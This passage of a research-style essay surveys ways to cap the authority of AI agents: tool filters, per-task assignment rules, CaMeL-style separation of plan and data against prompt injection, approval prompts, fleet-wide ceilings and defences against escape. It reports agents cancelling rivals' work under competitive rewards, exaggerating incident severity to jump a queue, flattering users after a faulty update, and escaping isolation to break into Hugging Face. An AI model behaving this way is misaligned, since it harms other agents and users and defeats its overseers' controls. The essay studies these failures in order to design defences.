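| Read one chosen message, send one message to the bookkeeper | The bookkeeper receives one misleading message | Search for the invoice |

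The last grant is the safest, but before issuing it someone has to find the invoice, which is most of the job. Even then, a misleading message could persuade the bookkeeper to pay the wrong account.

### Instructions compared with a filter

Many developers simply tell the model which tools it may use. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this approach with 507 tools, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, the most relevant tool belonged to a domain the agent was not authorised to use. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent to refund $5,000.

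Three fairly small models attempted every task under three conditions: with all the tools from both domains and no guidance, with the same tools and a written list of the permitted ones, and with only the tools that an outside filter let through. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the model called a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Written list | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
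| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

Models given a written list of tools disobeyed it at rates of 4% to 37%. The higher rates, 48.5% to 68.5%, come from runs in which the models had no instructions about which tools to use, so they don't measure disobedience. Lee and Lee nevertheless cite them as the failure rate of instructions in the prompt, and Uppala's abstract gives the same impression.

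Those rates may be higher than in normal use, because the experiment forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate test, the models were free to call nothing when their permitted tools could not satisfy a request. With only a written list, Haiku called nothing in 99% of those cases and Llama in 13%.

The 0% follows from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. A second check refuses the call if the model guesses a hidden tool's name. Preparing the filtered list took about 1.5 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

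The filter's effect on legitimate requests depended on the model. Compared with the written list, it raised Llama's success rate from 78% to 82%, lowered Qwen's from 61% to 49% and left Haiku's at about 19%. The filter never refused a permitted call, so Qwen's success rate must have fallen because of how it chose among the remaining tools.

This kind of filter is also coarse. It hides the refund tool from the analytics agent, but a payments agent keeps the tool and can refund any customer any amount unless another check prevents it.

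### Agents that exceed their assignment

Companies usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task, and the assignments may change every hour. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) examined what agents do when their permissions are broader than their assignment. Kanchi counted an action as a violation if the system permitted it, the agent's written assignment didn't cover it, and it changed something assigned to another agent. The experiments involved no attacker, and nobody told the agents to interfere with each other.

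Kanchi tested eight models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3-Coder, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Two copies of the same model worked side by side in a simulated workplace. In one simulation, each copy had to prepare a software release on shared machines by a deadline. Each could cancel the other's work, although it was assigned only its own release.

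The main experiment used three of the models and sometimes made the agents compete. Under the competitive reward, an agent received

50 + (own score − other agent's score)/2.

An agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 therefore receives nothing. If it cancels the other's release, both score 0 and it receives 50. Kanchi also varied whether the agent's menu of actions listed interfering with the other release, and whether the menu described what interfering would achieve. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, out of 52 for each model and condition.

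| Reward | Interference listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Under the most tempting condition, the agents broke their assignment in 118 of 156 episodes. They never did so when the menu omitted the action, though they still had the tool for it. Shortening the menu is therefore an easy precaution, but it doesn't make the action impossible. In a smaller test in the second simulation, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten episodes when its menu omitted the action, although the paper's text states that no model did.

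Better judgment also helped. In that smaller test, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten episodes when the menu listed the action and its effect. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes across all conditions. They mostly said they held back because interfering would harm the other agent or be unfair to it, and less often because of the limits of their assignment. However, only ten episodes per model tested the most tempting version, and a model that interferes a quarter of the time could complete ten without interfering. GPT-6 Astra didn't interfere either, but it returned no text in more than 90% of its calls, so its result is weak evidence of restraint.

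Kanchi tested enforcement in the second simulation, a security team's incident queue. Each agent had to resolve one incident by a deadline, and both needed the same escalation slot, but there was enough time for both. One defence was a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. The other was a smaller AI model that judged each call before it ran.

Without enforcement, GLM-5 broke its assignment in 3 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek in 24 and Sonnet 4.5 in 27. The other agent missed its deadline in 14 of the DeepSeek episodes and 15 of the Sonnet ones. Both defences stopped every violation, and there was only one missed deadline in 240 defended episodes. With the fixed rule, both agents finished their work in all 40 episodes for every model, up from 16 for Sonnet and 21 for DeepSeek without it.

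The fixed rule needed no model calls and added no delay. The AI judge made 10 to 30 model calls per episode at about 0.8 seconds each, adding 8 to 25 seconds. It cost about a cent or less per episode, while the agents cost roughly 67 cents. The judge did not wrongly block anything under the study's main definition. But its decisions depended mostly on which incident was named in the call it was reviewing, and in a separate demonstration it blocked an action that would have helped the other agent.

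The remaining missed deadline came from an action that both defences allow. The queue gives the slot to the most severe incident, so an agent can take it by exaggerating the severity of its own. The agent changes only its own record, which is part of its assignment, but the other agent has to wait. Such exaggeration continued in a few defended episodes. Kanchi concludes that keeping agents within their assignment and preventing harm are separate guarantees.

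Enforcement had removed interference from the sequences of actions the agent could take, but not false reports, so the bound on worst-case harm still had to account for them. A company could prevent false reports too by having a person or a separate monitoring system set the severity. But an agent that discovered its incident was worse than anyone had thought would then have to wait for that person or system to correct the severity.

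Kanchi argues that companies can't issue new permissions for every task. But the fixed rule depends on an accurate record of which agent is handling which incident, which amounts to a permission list for each task. The experiment supplied an accurate record, but in a real company the rule could block an agent that has just taken over an incident if the record is an hour out of date.

### Separating the plan from the data

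The fixed rule checks what an action affects, but not what prompted it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025 to stop prompt injection, limits how far text from strangers can influence an agent. It uses two models. A planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program without reading the emails or web pages the program will handle. A quarantined model reads that material and can, for example, extract a date from it, but cannot call tools.

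For the invoice task, the program would search for the accountant's message, store it in a variable and send the contents to the bookkeeper. The planning model never reads the message, so an instruction injected into the message cannot add a step to the program.

A stranger might still corrupt the data that a correct program uses, such as the account number in a payment. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but unlike the capabilities described earlier, they don't grant access to a resource. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

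A value that the program derives from two others inherits the restrictions of both. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

and the agent may send *z* only to people in that set. Suppose the accountant and the bookkeeper may both read the invoice, but only the accountant may read a letter about salaries. The agent can't send the bookkeeper a summary of the two documents, even if the summary happens to mention no salaries. The rule protects the letter without anyone having to judge the summary, but it sometimes blocks a harmless message.

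### How much work the separation costs

Researchers often measure how much these limits reduce task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, without attacks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of the tasks when unprotected and 30.0% with CaMeL. In the attack tests, 31% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none succeeded with CaMeL.

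The loss has two causes. The first is that the planning model must write its program before the data is read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on other multi-step professional tasks by running CaMeL without any policies. Success rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at writing a working program without seeing the data first.

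The policies themselves are the other cause. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. Turning the policies on lowered success from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with another model. Strict policies make some tasks impossible. For example, an owner may ask the agent to read a bill and pay it when the policy forbids payments based on an outside file.

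Newer systems recover much of the lost work. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, tries out its program on invented data before it touches the real account. The program may also *endorse* particular data, or treat it as trusted, but the agent has to decide this before it reads anything from outside. *SecureClaw* (2026) lets the agent choose each step after reading the last result, as agents usually do. AgentSys manages what the agent keeps in its memory. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed when not under attack, beside the same study's result for CaMeL.

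| New system | Tasks | CaMeL (%) | New system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys | All | 30.0 | Slightly above 63.5 |
| SecureClaw | All | 29.9 | 60.8 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 37.5 | 75.0 |

SecureClaw let a few attacks through, while CaMeL stopped all 629. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296. The banking results come from only 16 tasks, so they are uncertain by about 20 points either way.

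In both of Randori's failures, the owner had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Once the program has endorsed the file, a rule about where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks, 54% to 62.5% depending on the model.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of these defences use the wrong comparison. Those studies let the unprotected agent send emails and move money freely, whereas many real agents must ask a person first. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24% of the tasks alone. It completed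 36% when it had to ask only about actions that broke an information-flow policy, and the researchers' own system, Prudentia, completed 59%.

By this measure, the limits make an agent more useful to an owner who would otherwise insist on approving each action, but an owner who would have let the agent run freely can't use it for tasks the policy blocks.

Adding permission checks to an existing tool can also make an agent much less able to complete its tasks without clearly reducing attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent, a system of rules for tool calls, to agents that work through a command line. Task success fell by 64% to 75% on three of four models, with no clear reduction in successful attacks. This doesn't show that Progent fails outside that adaptation. Command lines are probably a hard case, because one general-purpose command can do almost anything.

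### Who writes the policy

To stop agents from loosening their own limits, Lee and Lee propose that an agent may draft a policy but must never be able to put it into force. In their design, a person approves the draft, and the system that publishes policies rejects any draft without that approval.

The reviewer also has to approve changes to the labels that mark how sensitive each data field is. Lee and Lee made 90 changes to a data-sharing agreement between companies, and six of them altered only these labels. All six changed what the system allowed, but an automatic check that compared the old and new policy texts passed every one. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

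The harder problem for most people is predicting what a task will need. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. They found that permissions set in advance may not fit a later situation, and that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated reviews they can't inspect. For example, an agent fixing a website might discover halfway through that the fault lies in the payment system. A policy written beforehand would either block the repair or have given the agent access to payments from the start.

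*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software developers make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for another way after a request is denied. This is useful if the alternatives are safe, but it means that a policy has to cover every way of producing the same effect.

Confining an agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with few permissions, avoids many of these decisions at first. But the owner has to configure each new thing the agent needs, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.

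### Approving every request

Asking a person to approve each action avoids having to write a policy in advance, but the protection depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, but a user who approves nearly all of them may have stopped reading them, a problem security researchers call *approval fatigue*.

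Some users switch off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

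Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviews because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. According to the study, repeated approvals may reflect habit rather than growing trust. A system that learns its rules from past approvals could therefore allow actions that nobody considered.

Approvals work better if there are fewer of them and each one covers a meaningful decision. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten jobs. Prudentia can ask the owner to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for an earlier Microsoft system, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%). The owner has to read the email carefully, though, because a harmful job they miss would run without another check.

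Like a per-action limit, judging each request separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most manual approvals with an automated review. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every safety measure tested, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Part of that difference may come from who chooses to use it. Auto mode may well be safer than a tired person, but it still relies on judgment. In a benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, automated permission systems missed some attempts to exceed the user's request when the wording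 was deliberately ambiguous.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). A user can interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but has no time to stop a single command that does its damage in seconds.

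## Many agents, indirect harm and attacks on the limit

A company that runs 10,000 agents and caps each one's losses at $500 a day can lose up to $5 million in a day. This limit holds whatever makes the agents fail, and whether or not they fail together, because it is the sum of the individual caps. But it protects the company only if the company could survive losing $5 million.

### Faults that many agents share

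The average loss is far smaller. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and loses its full $500 when it does. About ten agents then fail each day, at a cost of $5,000. If the failures are independent, the company will lose more than $12,500 in a day less than once a century.

Now suppose that all the agents receive the same updates, and that on 0.1% of days a faulty update makes every agent fail. The average loss is still $5,000 a day, but the company loses nothing on most days and $5 million about once every three years.

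| Cause of failure | Average day | Average of the worst 1% of days | Worst possible day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | $5,000 | About $9,700 | $5 million |
| One shared fault | $5,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

Adding more agents does not dilute a shared fault, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove. Let *M* be the loss per agent when the shared fault strikes, *p* its daily probability and *μ* the average loss per agent from independent faults. If *w* is the share of days that count as the worst, and *p* is no larger than *w*, then in a very large fleet the average loss per agent on those days approaches

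*Mp*/*w* + *μ*.

In the example with only a shared fault, this is $500 × 0.001/0.01 = $50 per agent, a hundred times the daily average of $0.50. It would still be $50 with a million agents. With only independent faults, the loss per agent on the worst days falls towards the ordinary average as the fleet grows.

A company that controls its own updates can release them in stages. If 100 agents receive an update first, a fault costs at most $50,000 on the first day. This works only if somebody notices the fault before the other 9,900 agents receive the update.

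Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent has links to *c* others on average and passes on a fault through each link with probability *q*. If *c* is 4 and *q* is 20%, each faulty agent infects 0.8 others on average, and a typical outbreak ends after about five agents. If *q* is 50%, each infects two others, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to 8% of the fleet, or $400,000 in the example. But an attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach 80%. The isolation must also block messages between groups, because a compromised agent may persuade another to do something harmful.

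### Different models with similar errors

A company could try to avoid shared faults by using several different models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how differently models behave. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how much of each model's trading could be explained by the gap between the market price and the true value. They then compared the models on the unexplained part of their trading, which could include mistakes, habits and reactions to news.

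These leftovers tended to move together, and more so for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If *N* models have leftovers with variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely they vary) and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of different models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half that value. The link with capability is less certain, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

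Similar behaviour can also be useful. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so part of the effect came from agents following this instruction rather than from a shared error of reasoning. A limit on each agent's trades would not have stopped them from all pushing the price in the wrong direction.

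The same problem occurs in software written for reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. A repeat with 48 programs written by 23 AI models also found many shared failures.

Companies also have few suppliers to choose from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It points out that each company offers several families of models with different weaknesses, which makes it less likely that all its customers' agents fail together. But agents that use different companies' models can still share a weakness, such as a flaw in a protocol that nearly every agent uses.

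Mixing AI agents with ordinary programs may work better than using agents alone. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system whose 21 agents could turn out to be "a single hidden bet" if they all used the same model. It recommends adding fixed programs whose behaviour does not depend on a language model. The same reasoning supports using a simple program to enforce the limit, because whatever confuses the agents is unlikely to affect the program's arithmetic.

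### A ceiling for the whole fleet

A company can also limit the total directly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* calls its version *bounded action authority*. An agent may take an action alone only if the action's consequence, such as the size of a refund, is at or below a ceiling *κ*. A person must approve anything larger. A second ceiling, *K*, limits the agent's total over a rolling period. An agent that breaches it cannot act alone until someone has reviewed the case. People outside the agent's development team set and review the ceilings.

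Because the limit applies over a rolling period, an agent can't use one full allowance just before a reset and another just after it, as it can with a monthly spending cap.

For agents that share a model, the paper recommends monitoring the total across all of them as well. Monitoring alone doesn't bound the loss, as the unread emails at Knight Capital showed. The shared ceiling is a hard limit only if every agent's actions must pass through a point that enforces it.

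A hard ceiling of $100,000 a day for the 10,000 agents would cut the worst day's loss from $5 million to $100,000. But if the agents had no individual caps, one runaway agent could spend the full $100,000 and leave the other 9,999 unable to work. With the $500 caps, it would take 200 runaway agents to reach the ceiling. An attacker might use up the $100,000 on purpose to shut the service down.

The company could reduce this problem by guaranteeing each agent $5 a day and putting the other $50,000 in a common pool. A runaway agent could then drain the pool but not the other agents' guaranteed money. The worst case would still be $100,000, but the company could not give an idle agent's $5 to a busy one.

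A shared ceiling can also stop useful work when many agents have a good reason to act at once. If a storm grounds an airline's planes, thousands of passengers may ask for refunds on the same day. A faulty update might produce a similar total. A strict ceiling would delay refunds just when passengers need them, and sending every request to a person would create a long queue. The airline could have someone raise the ceiling in an emergency, but that person would have to judge correctly whether the emergency was real.

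### Limits across companies

A limit on a whole market needs someone with the power to enforce it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, groups agents by who can govern them. A company can change or stop all the agents in its own system. When several companies connect their agents under agreed rules, each controls only its own. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Some harmful interactions between agents are therefore outside any single company's control.

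A payment network could cap payments from many companies' agents, and an AI provider could limit requests to its own models. But the payment network doesn't see what the agents tell people, and the provider doesn't see agents that run on a competitor's model.

In finance, firms can harm each other through prices even if each one stays within its limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* illustrates this with a simulation of two trading agents that use the same public information. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. The paper attributes the increase to greater reliance on the shared information, but most of it occurs because the simulation also raises each agent's own chance of a loss from 60% to 85%. Two independent agents with those chances would both lose 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under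 stress, so the shared information adds only about three percentage points in calm markets and seven under stress.

The paper's historical example is stronger evidence. In August 2007, one or more large investment funds had to sell shares quickly, and the falling prices caused losses at other funds that held similar shares. Limits can make such a chain of sales worse. If many funds must sell after a 10% loss, each fund's sales may push the next over its limit.

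### Harm with no natural unit

Harm is harder to add up when it isn't financial. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* suggests that a company score other actions, such as suspending a customer's account, on its own scale of severity and count them under the same ceilings. If a suspension scores 20 points and a dollar of refunds scores one, a ceiling of 1,000 points allows $1,000 in refunds or 50 suspensions. Someone has to choose these scores, and treating a suspension as equal to a $20 loss may understate the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent that day because of it.

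Nagaraj and Lee argue that no exchange rate between such harms is defensible, and they keep each kind separate. A bank could do this by allowing an agent $1,000 in refunds, five suspensions and no disclosures of customer data a day. This avoids exchange rates, but counting still treats unlike cases as equal. A leaked address is an annoyance for most customers but could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

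Another advantage of money is that a company can hold some in reserve to make up for a loss, whereas no reserve can undo a disclosure. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, detection cannot reduce irreversible harm. Only prevention can, such as taking away the agent's access to the data. The result follows almost directly from their assumption that reviewers cannot catch the harmful action before it happens. They acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if reviewers can block some of these actions. A company that holds every outgoing file for an hour while somebody checks it may therefore get useful protection without cutting off access.

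### When the output is text

A company can strictly limit how much an agent discloses by restricting the form of its answers. Suppose an agent knows a random 16-digit code and can only answer yes or no. Twenty answers can form 2²⁰ different sequences, or about a million. Even if the agent is trying to help a thief, these answers raise the thief's chance of guessing the code to only about one in ten billion. This limit holds however clever the agent is, as long as nothing else leaks information, such as how long it takes to answer.

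The same restriction does little to make advice safe. If somebody asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, a wrong "yes" could kill them. The agent can cause this harm without a card, password or robot arm, because a person carries out the action.

A faulty update to a chatbot can affect very many people in this way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If only one user in a million had acted on dangerous encouragement, 500 people would have done so, and a limit on the model's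 tools would not have helped them.

Text can also commit a company. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites the case in support of bounded action authority. However, a ceiling on the refunds a chatbot can pay does not stop it from promising refunds. The airline would have to treat promises as actions too, perhaps by limiting the chatbot to approved statements about fares. Customers with unusual questions would then have to wait for staff.

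Dangerous knowledge is harder to limit, because the length or price of an answer doesn't indicate the worst harm it could do. Instructions for making a poison may do no harm in the hands of a thousand readers but help one murderer. A program outside the model can block such answers, and the model cannot override it, but the block depends on the program recognising them correctly. Blocking whole subjects would be more reliable, but a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need some of the same information.

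A limit on the number of messages restricts how many people an agent can reach, but not what it persuades them to do. An agent allowed to send only ten emails a day could still convince a finance director to transfer $1 million.

A person between the agent and the action is a safeguard only if they check what they receive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can misuse systems with little autonomy to cause severe harm. It also considers a slower process, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until people can no longer take them back. Each step might be small and welcome. A limit on single actions would not prevent this, because the harm is the loss of the ability to reverse the whole arrangement. People can avoid this outcome if they keep the power, skills and alternatives they need to change course.

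### Agents that break the limit

A limit is hard only if the agent can't alter or get around it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Such an escape breaks the premise of the bound on worst-case harm, which is that the agent stays within the permitted actions. Suppose an agent can cause at most *B* of harm within the limit and *H* outside it, and escapes with probability *ε*. Its average harm is then at most

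*B* + *εH*.

If an agent has a $500 daily cap and a one-in-10,000 chance each day of bypassing it and reaching an account that holds $5 million, its average daily loss is at most $500 + $500 = $1,000. Cutting the cap to $50 lowers this bound only to $550. Keeping less money in the account or making the cap harder to bypass would help the owner more. Because the agent can bypass the cap, the worst case is a $5 million loss, and the cap alone doesn't guarantee that the owner could survive it.

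A second barrier helps if the two fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each and the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000. If the same software flaw defeats both, the chance is still 1%. The experiments with independently written programs suggest that engineers should not assume independence just because two teams wrote the barriers. A flaw in a widely used enforcement program could also let many companies' agents past their limits at once.

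### How much limits can do

Some researchers want governments to set ceilings for all developers, so that safety does not depend on each company's caution. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's agency separately from its intelligence, based on how rigid its preferences are, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. Regulators could ban systems above a maximum level, set stricter limits for sensitive uses, and require tests before release. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

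Boddy and Joseph would train simple detectors on the model's internal activity to measure these traits, then shift that activity to turn each trait up or down with what they call "agency sliders". They have not yet tested the approach on agents. Even if it worked, an agent's passwords and permissions would still allow the same actions, so an agent with little persistence could delete a database with its first command. The sliders might make an agent less likely to look for a way around a limit, so they would complement restrictions on its authority. Turning down persistence would also make an agent less useful, since persistence helps it finish difficult work.

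The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more sceptical about relying on restrictions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what an AI system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do. Bostrom argues that capability control can only be temporary if the system is far more intelligent than people, partly because it might trick its human guards into letting it out. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that people can't expect to keep such a genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". He therefore thinks developers must also give the system good values. A summary from IEET, a technology think tank, adds that either method has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because people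 may be unable to correct it afterwards.

How far this argument applies to other agents depends on whether a limit gets weaker as the agent becomes more capable. A guard the agent can talk to probably gets weaker, while a $300 prepaid card does not, although a more capable agent may find another source of money. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar distinction in a model of an arms race, where defenders have to keep improving their detection as attackers improve, but completely removing a dangerous power protects against attackers of any ability. However, growing capability can also open new routes to harm in their model, and defenders would have to find and close those.

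Some jobs require authority that is itself dangerous, so safety depends mostly on good judgment. An agent that runs a power grid may need to cut off one city to prevent a blackout across the country, but if it can do that, it can also cut off the city by mistake. The operator can require a second opinion or limit how many districts the agent disconnects at once, but a limit strict enough to rule out the mistake would also stop the agent from preventing the blackout. People accept the same risk with surgeons and pilots, whom they train and test for years because no rule could make every permitted action harmless.

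But judgment is hard to verify, and better judgment in each agent may not make the fleet safer. If more capable models also make more similar errors, as Ross and colleagues suggest, failures could become rarer but affect more agents at once. Suppose an improved model cuts each agent's daily chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.01%, but all 10,000 agents now fail together. The average loss falls from $5,000 to $500 a day, while the chance of losing $5 million in a day rises from practically zero to one in 10,000. A shared ceiling would still limit that loss.

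Defenders of limits can accept much of Bostrom's argument and still want limits now. Bostrom himself said that restrictions could be useful in the early stages of development. Ordinary limits could have contained both the $50,000 computing bill and the deletion of PocketOS's database, neither of which involved an agent trying to escape human control. When an agent makes a small mistake under a strict cap, its owner also has a chance to fix the fault before granting it more authority, but this helps only if the owner investigates the mistake instead of simply raising the cap.
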